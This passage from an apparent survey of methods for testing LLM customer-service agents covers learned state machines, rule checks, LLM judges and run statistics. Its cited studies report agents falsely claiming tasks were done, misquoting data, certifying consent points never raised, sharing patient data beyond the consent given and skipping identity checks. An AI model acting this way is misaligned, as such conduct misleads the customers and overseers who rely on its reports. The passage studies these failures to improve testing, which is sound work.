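To find out whether the graph helped, they compared four ways of generating boundary tests from the same kind of exploration:

| What the test generator used | Distinct boundaries, range over the four agents | Duplicate tests | Confirmed failing runs, all agents and repetitions |
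|---|---|---|---|
| transcripts | 36.2–39.0 | 7–26% | 32 |
| transcripts and a randomly chosen turn for each test | 28.0–36.2 | 21–43% | 39 |
| transcripts and a written summary of the graph | 35.6–41.0 | 15–23% | 21 |
| AgentEval: transcripts, summary and a target node for each test | 38.8–46.0 | 5–19% | 43 |

AgentEval covered the most boundaries for every agent, with 2.0 to 7.0 more than the version with only a summary of the graph and 0.6 to 9.6 more than the version with only transcripts. The smallest of these differences are well within the variation between repetitions. Random turns covered the fewest boundaries but led to almost as many confirmed failing runs as AgentEval. The numbers of failing runs are small and one fault can appear in several runs, but they suggest that covering more boundaries doesn't necessarily find many more faults.

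Lin and colleagues found that replacing the planned opening sessions with free exploration made little difference. Coverage of documented behaviours fell by about three percentage points for three agents and rose by three for the retail agent, which is also within the variation.

They then deliberately altered one reply in each of 89 correct transcripts, so that the agent gave a wrong value or skipped a check. The judge caught an average of 74.3 of these faults. They also made faulty agents and ran the relevant tests on them. The tests exposed an average of 28.0 of the 32 agents with a changed rule in the prompt, but only 17.0 of the 29 with a tool that returned or stored wrong data.

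The retail agents with faulty tools had the lowest rate, 3.4 of 8. Often the agent worked out the correct value from the rest of the conversation and ignored the tool's wrong one, so its reply was right and the judge passed it. At other times the agent noticed the problem and transferred the customer to a human, as its policy required, and the judge returned "inconclusive". A tester with access to the tool results could have found the broken tool in both cases.

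Even these detection rates apply only to faults that can appear in the conversation, because Lin and colleagues left out all others. If a tool silently changes a refund amount and the agent's replies stay the same, AgentEval cannot detect the fault.

### Why a learned model can't judge the agent

A handwritten model can serve as an oracle because its author has decided what the agent should do, but a learned model contains only what the agent did, including its mistakes. If, during exploration, the refund agent made a second refund request whenever a customer complained, the graph would have an arrow from one refund request to another, and later double requests would match the graph. If the agent never asked for confirmation, the graph would have no confirmation node for AgentEval to target.

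Functional tests can copy mistakes too, because their pass criteria include the prices and other values that the agent gave during exploration. In one test, the retail agent told a customer that two kettles differed in price by $7.01, when the difference was $8.01. If the agent had made that mistake during exploration, the test would have expected $7.01, and a corrected agent that answered $8.01 would have failed.

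For boundary tests, AgentEval assumes that a correct agent will ask, refuse or correct the customer instead of silently continuing. This assumption is generally reasonable but can conflict with a firm's policy, and the auditor rejected some of the banking tests for that reason.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) provide larger-scale evidence in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They built state machines from successful and failed agent runs recorded in twelve public datasets. Each machine's state is determined by the agent's latest activity, so the permitted steps are those of a directly-follows graph, which links each activity to those that came immediately after it in the recorded runs. Most steps that occurred only once are excluded. The machines had between 7 and 43 states.

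The fraction of a run's events that the machine could follow was no better than chance at separating failed runs from successful ones. On τ²-bench, one machine built from the runs of four language models could follow every step each model took, so the models' different failures weren't visible in the sequence of activities.

The machines rejected nearly all runs whose events the researchers had shuffled. They were worst at detecting runs with a single missing event, and on one dataset rejected only 61% of them. This weakness is important for testing agents because a skipped identity check is a missing event.

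Failure prediction worked much better when a statistical classifier also used details such as how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were and how unusual its transitions were. For the telecom agents, the classifier gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one about 94% of the time. But the researchers trained it on runs already marked as successes or failures, so the standard of correctness came from outside the learned machine.

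A learned model can therefore show a person what to examine. Somebody who knows the refund policy can mark the forbidden arrows in the graph, and the tester can then use the corrected graph as an oracle. The tester can also build graphs before and after an update and have a person decide whether each difference is a fault.

### Active automata learning

Exploratory chats leave it to chance which behaviours appear. Active automata learning chooses its experiments to identify the machine. The original algorithm, L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, uses two types of query:

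- In a membership query, the learner asks whether the target machine accepts a particular sequence. For a system that replies to inputs, the learner resets the system, sends a sequence of inputs and records the outputs, which is also known as an output query.
- In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine. A teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a sequence for which the proposed machine and the real system behave differently.

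The learner treats two histories as leading to the same state until some continuation produces different outputs after each. For example, a customer's "please try again" should lead to a new refund request after a rejection notice but not immediately after "accepted", so the learner needs two states. When it finds no more differences, it proposes a state machine, and it uses any counterexample to find another state to split.

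If the system is deterministic, the set of inputs is small and the teacher is perfect, this process ends with an exact model. Lin and colleagues note in passing that a conversational agent doesn't answer either type of query.

One difficulty with membership queries is that the same messages can produce different replies. Suppose the replies to each query get their usual labels 95% of the time, and the learner needs 200 queries. The probability that all 200 queries give the usual labels is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the learner makes each query five times and takes the majority result, the probability rises to about 79%, but this takes 1,000 conversations. The majority vote would also remove rare failures from the model, so an agent that refunds too early in 5% of runs would look correct.

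The learner also needs a finite list of inputs, but a customer can type anything. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) warns that the algorithm may perform badly or never finish if the set of inputs and outputs is huge or infinite. Grouping messages under labels makes the list finite, but two messages with the same label may get different replies. A reset may also be incomplete, because starting a new chat doesn't necessarily clear the agent's stored memory or undo an earlier refund.

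With a black-box system, nobody is available to answer equivalence queries. Membership queries can't replace them entirely, since finitely many answers generally don't identify the whole machine, as *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes. According to *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), practitioners approximate equivalence queries by running a set of tests to look for a counterexample.

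Passing every test doesn't prove that the learned model is equivalent to the agent. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) points out that, for any finite set of tests, one can construct a different machine that gives the same outputs on all of them. For example, tests with at most five customer complaints can't reveal that an agent gives in after the sixth. Testers can get a guarantee for ordinary machines if they know an upper limit on the number of states, but an agent's reply can depend on everything in its context, and nobody knows a useful limit on the number of states that allows.

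### Learning from recorded runs

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) avoids queries by learning from runs that have already taken place. The researchers applied it to a penetration-testing agent, which looks for security weaknesses by trying to exploit them. In each run, the agent started with an ordinary user account on a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine and tried to gain full control. The researchers recorded 20 runs on each of 12 such machines, with at most 20 turns per run. Unlike AgentEval, ATLAS had access to the agent's commands and their output, which correspond to tool calls and tool results.

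A language model proposed categories for the commands and outputs, merged those with similar meanings, and then assigned every step to a pair of categories. For example, a command that lists a user's administrator rights might produce an output in the category "exploitable rights". The researchers also marked the end of each run as a success or a failure.

An algorithm called Alergia then arranged the labelled runs in a tree and merged branches that continued in statistically similar ways. The result is a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition. Alergia can give one activity several states if different things tend to follow it, while a directly-follows graph always gives it one. With enough sessions, Alergia could therefore separate a request to confirm a refund from a request to confirm an address, even if both had the same label.

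On one machine, after the agent found that it had unrestricted administrator rights, it took control immediately in only 30% of cases and explored further first in the rest. A single successful transcript wouldn't reveal this pattern.

The probabilities are imprecise, though. If all 20 runs reached that point, 30% means six runs, and a 95% confidence interval extends from about 12% to 54%. The chain for another machine had 57 states, but 20 runs of at most 20 turns give at most 400 steps, or about seven per state. Keeping only the shortest paths to success reduced that chain to seven states and showed that the crucial step was reading the machine's command history.

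To see whether the chains contained useful information, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to guide two smaller language models, with five attempts on each machine:

| Guidance | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| most common successful path | 1 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| short written strategy | 5 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| detailed written strategy | 5 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
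| one suggestion at a time, based on the current state | 17 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

The last method worked best, probably because a program tracked the current state and the small model only had to carry out the next step. A tester could similarly use a learned chain to choose a simulated customer's next message. But ATLAS also stored the actual commands from the recorded runs, and no comparison tested the small models with those commands but without the chain, so some of the improvement may come from the commands.

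The experiment shows that learned chains can help an agent complete a task, but it didn't measure whether they help a tester find faults. The researchers haven't yet tried ATLAS outside penetration testing, and they expect long runs and changing tasks to make the labelling and the learning harder.

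## Failures found by checking steps and claims as well as results

Comparing final records can show that the agent never issued a refund, but not that it issued one before checking who was asking for it. The table below applies the refund shop's conditions to seven common failures. The last column assumes that the tester only compares the final database with the correct one.

| Failure | Condition that exposes it | What the tester needs to see | Does comparing final databases find it? |
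|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped identity check | evidence precondition: a "yes" from verify_identity for this customer comes before the refund | tool calls and results | no, if the customer was genuine |
| Action before confirmation | evidence precondition: the customer confirms this order and amount before the call | messages and tool calls, in order | no, if the customer did want the refund |
| Duplicate write | state precondition: no refund for this order is pending or paid | tool calls, or the provider's records | yes, if the database lists every request; the refunded total may hide it |
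| Missing write | end state: a refund that the customer is owed and has confirmed has a request | tool calls or the database | yes |
| Change to an unrelated record | postcondition: the new request is the only difference | the database before and after the call | yes, if the comparison covers every record |
| False claim of completion | each action that the agent reports matches a successful call and the record | messages, tool calls and the database | it finds the missing action but not the claim |
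| Misreported data | each value in a message matches the tool results so far | messages and tool results | no |

The last two conditions are new. The refund model had conditions for tool calls but none for what the agent tells the customer.

### Comparing what an agent reads, does and says

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, check messages as well as actions. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, divides an agent's actions into reads, which fetch information, writes, which change records, and messages to the customer. It then makes four comparisons:

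- Policy compliance: the agent's actions must obey the written policy.
- Policy faithfulness: what the agent says about the policy must agree with the policy.
- Execution consistency: the actions that the agent reports must agree with its tool calls.
- Data faithfulness: the data in the agent's messages must agree with the tool results it has seen.

Suppose a customer wants to move a $200 flight to another day, and the policy charges $50 for the change. An agent that quotes the old fare as $150 fails on data faithfulness. If it says the change is free, it fails on policy faithfulness. If it changes the booking before the customer agrees, it fails on policy compliance. An agent could make any of these three errors and still leave the correct booking in the database. An agent that says it has changed the booking without calling the booking tool fails on execution consistency.

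Two more checks test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. As in CRM-Agent-Bench, one failed check sets the score to 0. A run is a corrupt success if it ends in the required state, and so passes the benchmark's own test, but fails any of the six checks.

Cao and colleagues applied this to the airline and retail domains of τ-bench, with four runs per task. They tested agents built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all since superseded. GPT-5 was also the judge, and it received the policy, the task's correct solution and the full transcript.

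| Domain and model | Success | Success with all six checks | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | pass^4 with all six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Kimi | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline, Mistral | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

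In retail, Mistral has a higher success rate than Kimi, but a lower one when success also requires following the rules. Breaches also vary from run to run. GPT-5 completed 87% of the retail tasks in at least one of four runs without a breach, but only 24% in all four, so a tester who ran each task once would miss many of the breaches.

Some corrupt successes could have cost money. One customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed the membership as "regular", but then transferred the case to a human colleague with a summary calling the customer a Gold member. The run got full marks because the agent had changed nothing in the database, but the colleague might well have paid compensation based on that summary.

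In another run, Mistral quoted $69 for an upgrade without looking up the price. The customer agreed to pay $69 from a gift card, and the tool charged $209. The final database was correct, because the customer was supposed to get the upgrade and $209 was its real price. A check that only looked for a "yes" before the call would also have passed this run. The condition has to compare the amount the customer confirmed with the amount the tool charged.

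Kimi twice offered to pay a refund onto a travel certificate, which the booking tool doesn't accept for changes. When the call failed, the agent used the customer's gift card instead, without asking. In one of these conversations it also gave the departure time of an 11 p.m. flight as 5 p.m.

### Rules taken from the prompt

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract the explicit rules from an agent's prompt and tool descriptions so that they can be checked. For the airline agent, it listed 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order and combination of actions. It also predicts which tool calls the task should need. Separate language-model judges then score the trace from 0 to 100 against each list. GPT-5 mini did all of this at a cost of about two cents per trace.

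Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex to check 424 τ²-bench traces from agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all older models. AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude traces with a perfect benchmark score.

Of the 723 violations that AgentPex found in Claude's traces, 449 broke a single formatting rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer in the same message as a tool call. Most such messages do no harm, but the rule is meant to stop the agent from reporting a result it hasn't seen, as when it writes "I've cancelled your flight" alongside the cancellation call.

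The other faults can be small, as one trace with a perfect benchmark score shows. A customer with seven bookings asked the agent to find and cancel the duplicates, and it cancelled the right two. AgentPex took off points because the agent remarked that the itinerary "now makes more sense", combined text with tool calls, and didn't read the bookings again afterwards. The language model had included this second reading in the plan it predicted for the task. Rereading the bookings is good practice, but skipping it was hardly disobedience, because the agent never received the plan.

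A firm that chooses an agent by violation counts or average score could also end up with one that puts accounts at risk. GPT-4.1 broke the formatting rule 29 times and o4-mini never did. On rules about order, o4-mini scored 80.6 and Claude 59.2. But o4-mini was the only one of the three that changed accounts without the required identity check, and AgentPex recorded it doing so seven times.

### A program that checks every action

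*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests newer models and uses a program to grade them. Each of its 47 simulated cases is based on a real one in which a patient advocate helped someone get care. In one case, a patient's walker has broken, and the agent has to find out who pays for a new one, get a prescription, order the walker and make sure it arrives. The agent also needs the patient's consent before it contacts the clinic or the insurer on the patient's behalf.

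The program checks each action when the agent takes it. A run gets a "strict pass" only if it meets four conditions:

1. It reaches every required outcome.
2. The agent has the necessary permission for every protected action.
3. Every fact that the agent uses in an action, a message or a form comes from a source it has already consulted, and agrees with that source.
4. The agent takes no prohibited action.

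In the terms of the refund model, the second condition is a state precondition and the third is an evidence precondition.

Vasudevan and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each case, which gave 1,974 runs. Of these, 921 reached every outcome and 667 also kept the rules. The other 254, or 28% of the runs with a complete result, were corrupt successes. The share differed a good deal between models:

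| Model | Reached every outcome | Strict pass | Share of complete runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 14% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Grok 4.6 by almost 16 percentage points when only outcomes are scored, but the two are level on strict passes. The confidence intervals are wide because there are only 47 cases, and Vasudevan and colleagues don't rank the top six models.

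The most common breach was a missing permission, which occurred in 164 of the 254 runs. In 126 runs the agent acted or wrote without evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited. Some runs had more than one kind of breach. Across all 1,974 runs, 82% of the permission failures involved the patient's consent, most often because the agent shared patient information without it.

In one case, Claude Opus 5 asked a patient who wanted a mobility scooter for consent to contact their primary care office, and the patient gave it. The agent then filled in the consent form and ticked a box to certify that the patient had reviewed when the consent would end and how to revoke it, although it had never raised either point. Later it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number, citing the consent that covered only the primary care office.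 A check for "the agent obtained consent" would pass this run. It has the same weakness as a refund rule that accepts an identity check on a different customer.

Complete runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that didn't, so the agents weren't breaking rules to save effort. In 76% of all runs, the agent opened a guide that explains when consent is necessary. A permission failure still followed in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of runs where the agent hadn't opened the guide.

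Planning seems to be the larger difficulty. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a known safe route, the strict-pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. The route names the consents that the agent must collect, so these results also show that the rules can be kept, but not that the agents would have thought to collect those consents on their own.

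Letting Muse Spark reason less lowered its outcome rate by 8.5 points and its strict-pass rate by 27 points. A firm that switched to this cheaper setting and tested only outcomes would see a drop about a third as large as the drop in the strict-pass rate.

### Trivial breaches and unreliable judges

One objection to these rates is that they count tactless remarks together with privacy breaches, and that a language model decided what counted as a breach. This objection applies to the three studies to different degrees.

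| | Cao and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues | Vasudevan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs with a breach | 27–78%, by model and domain | 83%, for one model | 28% overall |
| What counts as a breach | forbidden actions, false statements, ignored wishes or questions | any explicit instruction in the prompt, including style, and departures from a predicted plan | missing permission, missing evidence, prohibited actions |
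| Who decides | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | a program, after a language model has translated the agent's requests |
| Human check of the verdicts | 124 of 131 corrupt successes confirmed | 13 of 13 reported violations confirmed | none for the translation in the graded runs |

Severity matters most when interpreting the 83% figure, because one formatting rule accounts for most of the violations. AgentPex sorts violations into three severity levels, but the count of 48 traces includes all three. A single mistake can also lower scores under two headings if the language model puts the same instruction in two lists.

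The rates that Cao and colleagues report also mix large and small faults. Their score gives a wrong price the same weight as an incomplete summary of the policy, a limitation they acknowledge. Their case counts for the airline domain allow a rough separation. The agent did or offered something the policy didn't allow in 13 of GPT-5's 32 corrupt successes, 14 of Kimi's 36 and 23 of Mistral's 63. That is about 11%, 15% and 29% of each model's successful runs, compared with 27%, 38% and 78% for breaches of any kind. The smaller figures are probably too low because they leave out the false Gold membership.

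BABA-Bench leaves out most matters of taste, because Vasudevan and colleagues did not score another 134 conduct rules that would have needed a judgement about the transcript. A patient would mind most of the remaining breaches. But some of the benchmark's rules may be stricter than an experienced advocate would be. In seven of the hard cases, 52 runs reached every outcome but none passed, almost always because of one permission that nearly every agent missed. Those runs are a fifth of the 254 runs. No human advocate has attempted the simulated cases, so nobody knows whether people would miss the same permissions.

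The judges' reports mostly held up when checked, but the checks covered only failures the judges had reported, not ones they might have missed. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with 124 of them. In a separate sample of 150 reported errors, they confirmed 134. They also checked 171 reports of forbidden actions automatically, by looking for tool calls that weren't in the task's reference solution, and confirmed 155. This last test is weak because a legitimate call can be missing from the reference solution.

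All of these checks start from errors that the judge reported, so they measure false alarms and not missed breaches. Missed breaches are a particular concern where GPT-5 judged its own runs. If it overlooks the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, its 27% is too low and its lead over the other two models is too large. Sharma and colleagues looked at only two verdicts of "compliant", too few to show whether the judge misses breaches. Their 13 confirmed violations are also compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 75%.

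BABA-Bench uses a language model to translate agents' requests from ordinary English into operations that a program can check. The translator, GPT-5.6 Luna, is also one of the tested models. Two separate calls must agree on each translation, and a third settles disputes. If the translator misreads a request, the program will grade the wrong action.

The 28% and 78% rates come from different tasks and models, so the gap between them doesn't measure judge error. The 28% rate is an answer to the strongest version of the objection, because it comes from recent models and a program applied the rules. Testers who want a rate they can act on should decide how serious a breach of each rule would be before running the tests, and report serious breaches separately.

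### When the benchmark is wrong

Reading the transcripts also exposed faults in τ-bench. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket, but the policy doesn't allow it to be cancelled, changed or insured. GPT-5 correctly refused all three requests, although it also tried to transfer the customer to a human after being told not to. It then found a new flight for $186. The simulated customer accepted, but the same message included the marker that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 had no turn to book the flight.

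The run got full marks because the database hadn't changed. Had the agent made the booking that the customer wanted and the policy allows, it would have got zero. Cao and colleagues find three separate faults here:

- The task's design overlooked a legitimate solution.
- Two parts of the scoring contradict each other. The written criteria only forbid cancelling or changing the old booking, while the database comparison forbids any change at all.
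- The simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act.

The early ending also affects the count of corrupt successes. Cao and colleagues list 14 Mistral runs in which the agent's words and actions didn't match, and attribute four to the end marker. In those four, the agent didn't break a promise, because it never got a turn to act. A harness should let the agent respond to the final confirmation before it closes the run, or the tester should mark such runs as undecided.

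### Claims that the task is done

In a corrupt success, the agent gets the right result through a faulty procedure, whereas in a false success it says the task is done but the backend shows that it isn't. The fault-injection experiments showed that agents can invent answers after a tool fault, but false success also occurs when every tool works.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false claims of success in published τ²-bench runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of the 9,876 runs, 1,730 had failed. A program searched the last message of each failed run for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and for admissions such as "I cannot". It classed 616 failures (36%) as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous.

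The share was 45% in the airline domain, about 47% in retail and 3% in telecom, where the customer also has tools. Advani suggests that agents may make fewer false claims of success when a second party can check the result, but notes that telecom is a single domain with only 15 false successes. Across models, the share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason in writing that an action must have worked instead of checking.

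People agreed with 91.5% of the program's labels in a sample of 200. The labels may still be too broad. If an agent cancels a booking it should have left alone and reports "successfully cancelled", the task has failed but the claim is true. A tester who has the tool log can identify such cases by checking whether the agent took the action it reported.

Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email and payments. There the agent can end a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded a status, it wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). These runs come from two of the four agent designs that Advani had data for. He left out the other two because they always write "success" when they finish, and he also left out runs that stopped without any status. The 75.8%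 is therefore not the share of all AppWorld failures in which the agent claimed success. It is also a poor guide to current agents because the language models tested, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old.

BABA-Bench has newer figures, from blind reviewers who read the agents' final reports. They found 717 reports that clearly claimed completion, of which 233 (32%) came from runs with outcomes still missing. Customers can use this percentage to judge how far to trust a report of success. The same 233 reports make up about 22% of the 1,053 incomplete runs, which is closer to Advani's measure, the share of failures that the agent presents as successes. Clear claims of completion were correct 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. The reviewers often disagreed at first (kappa 0.48), no doubt partly because many reports mix finished and unfinished work.

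### Why judges believe a confident ending

A common way to monitor agents is to have a language model read each transcript and decide whether the task was completed. Advani tested this with five judge models and five prompts on about 300 τ²-bench runs. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.64, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

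The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani had removed the agent's last message. Adding the task's full specification to the prompt didn't help (0.63), so a lack of information about the task can't be the whole explanation. The agent's tone did sway the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, their failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher for failed runs that ended with an admission than for runs that ended with a confident claim. They judged a refund task by whether the agent said it had processed the refund, whatever the tool log contained.

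GPT-5 has a good record as a judge of corrupt successes, but it had a different task from Advani's judges. It already had the correct solution and had to point to a particular turn where the agent broke a rule. Advani's judges had to give one overall verdict, and none of the five is a current model. A narrow question is probably safer, such as "Which tool call issued the refund that the agent mentions in its last message?"

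A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did much better. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, its AUROC was about 0.83. If people had reviewed the 10% of runs that each method ranked most suspicious, they would have found 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. Half of the classifier's alarms would have been false. The classifier also needs training examples from the domain where it will be used. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70.

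Advani's AppWorld results show a similar contrast, 0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for the classifier, but they don't support the same conclusion because every run in that comparison had failed and only the status the agent reported differed. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored 0.5.

Neither method is necessary if the tester can read the backend. For each action the agent claims to have taken, the tester can find the matching tool call and look up the record it should have changed. Classifiers are for live systems where the tester can't do this, and they can help people choose which runs to read.

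### Measuring before claiming

Some false claims are preventable. In *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), agents designed mechanical parts by writing code, which let a program measure the finished shape exactly. A typical task asks for a flange with a ring of bolt holes. A crash is easy to notice, but if the code puts the holes on a circle of the wrong diameter, the part looks fine and doesn't fit.

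They counted a silent failure when the code produced a valid solid, the agent declared the part done, and at least one requirement was not met. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted 13 tasks three times in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Silent failures | Correct parts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the code once and gets no feedback | 22 of 156 | 64% |
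| The agent sees measurements of its part and can revise the code | 5 of 156 | 78% |
| One copy of the model plans, a second writes the code and a third checks the measurements | 4 of 156 | 62% |

The three-role version had the fewest silent failures, but it also produced fewer correct parts than the single agent with measurements. Some of its apparent caution came from withholding claims, so a tester should report both silent failures and correct parts.

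Without feedback, agents claimed 98% of the time that they had finished, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 reported 99% confidence on average but got 36% of the parts right.

In the second condition, the agent saw the dimensions of its part but not whether they were correct. It also had to see measurements of its final version before the harness would accept "done". To find out which of the two helped, Rodrigues and colleagues kept the measurements but dropped this requirement, so an agent could change the code and declare it done in the same message. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14 and the share of correct claims fell from 96% to 68%, so most of the benefit came from the requirement.

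The rule is an evidence precondition for a message instead of a tool call. In the refund shop, the agent could say "your refund has been paid" only after get_refunded_total had returned $40. Until then, it could say that it had requested the refund. The harness can enforce this rule for messages in a fixed format, and the tester can use the trace to check the other messages.

The oracle made mistakes even though its measurements were exact. Partway through the study, Rodrigues and colleagues tightened their checks and regraded 519 earlier attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. The original oracle had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set, or about a third.

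The program also wrongly failed some parts. Of the 31 silent failures in the table, 13 came from a single task, an L-shaped bracket whose description can reasonably be read as giving a base either 40 mm or 48 mm deep. The program was written for the 40 mm reading, but an engineer on the team, who graded parts without seeing the program's verdicts, chose the 48 mm one. The engineer also overturned 3 of the other 18 silent failures.

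## How many runs are needed and how good the test suite is

Even a perfect oracle can evaluate only the runs it receives. If the refund agent retries too early in 5% of runs, a set of ten runs will contain no early retries about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A tester therefore has to decide how many runs to make, and then check whether the tests can detect faults.

### Runs needed to see a rare fault

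Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent. All n runs miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs. If only 30% of runs reach a state with a pending refund, and the agent makes the mistake in 5% of those, then p = 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 and the tester needs 199 runs. Starting every run from a saved state with a pending refund reduces the number to 59. A weak oracle increases the number of runs needed. If 30% of runs reach the state and the oracle detects the mistake only 80% of the time, the tester needs 249 runs.

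These numbers are for one fault. If an agent has ten faults that each appear independently in 5% of runs, 59 runs have only a 61% chance of showing all ten. It takes 103 runs to raise that to 95%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the fault rate after n runs without the fault. At 95% confidence, the limit p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and −ln 0.05 is about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. After 100 runs without the fault, the limit is about 3%, so the agent could still make about 300 mistakes in 10,000 refunds. Only runs that reach the relevant state count towards n. If 30 of the 100 runs had a pending refund, the limit for mistakes in that state is about 10%.

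All of this fails when the runs aren't independent, usually because the tester repeats the same task. Suppose 5% of orders make the agent fail every time and the rest never do. Testing 59 randomly chosen orders gives a 95% chance of finding the fault, but testing one randomly chosen order 59 times gives only a 5% chance. In CRM-Agent-Bench, failures were concentrated on certain tasks, which suggests that real agents' failures depend partly on the task and partly on chance.

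Runs can affect one another through leftover records or stored memory, and an outage or unannounced model update can affect many runs made around the same time. Testers should reset records and memory between runs, spread the runs over many tasks, and report the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs.

### Verdicts that allow for chance

Many requirements set a minimum pass rate, and a small number of runs may not show whether the agent meets it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents software for detecting when a change to a prompt, tool or language model has made an agent worse. The software calculates a 95% Wilson confidence interval, a range of true pass rates that fit the observed results. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

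In Bhardwaj's example, the agent must pass at least 85% of the time. If it passes 45 of 50 runs, the interval extends from about 79% to 96%. This range includes 85%, so the result is inconclusive, as it still is after 90 passes in 100 runs. After 180 passes in 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%, and the agent meets the requirement.

More runs can resolve an inconclusive verdict of this kind, but a run that is undecided because of hidden events stays undecided. If 20 of 100 runs are undecided, the tester can calculate the interval twice, counting those 20 first as passes and then as failures.

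To save runs, AgentAssay also offers a sequential test, developed by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, that can stop after any run once the evidence is strong enough. The tester chooses an acceptable pass rate and an unacceptable one, say 90% and 80%, and keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each pass subtracts ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one, the agent passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89. With these settings, an agent passes after twenty straight passes from the start and fails after five straight failures.

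The worked example for these settings compares a fixed-size test of 109 runs with a sequential test that averages 52 runs for an agent at 90% and 34 for one at 80%. The paper's formulas instead give about 190 runs for the fixed test and an average of about 54 for each agent with the sequential test. The 190 comes from a formula for comparing two versions of an agent. A fixed test of a single version needs about 100 runs, so the sequential test saves roughly half.

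Bhardwaj reports a larger saving, 78%, from experiments with five language models and 7,605 runs. That is plausible for agents that nearly always pass or nearly always fail, because their tests stop soonest. But an early pass means only that the results fit a 90% pass rate much better than an 80% one. The agent's true pass rate may still be below 90%, since twenty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

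A large suite is likely to produce false alarms even if each test is reliable. With 50 scenarios and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. AgentAssay limits this risk with the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which applies the strictest threshold to the scenario with the strongest evidence of a fault and relaxes it step by step for the rest.

Testers look for ways to use fewer runs because runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex run costs $5 to $15, though Bhardwaj's own experiments cost only $227, or about three cents per run. One proposal is to reduce each trace to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how many steps it took, and to compare the fingerprints of two versions of the agent. Bhardwaj reports that this detected 86% of changes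 in behaviour where pass/fail results detected none. But a pass/fail test can't detect a change that leaves the pass rate the same, and some such changes are harmless, so somebody still has to decide whether a changed fingerprint means a fault.

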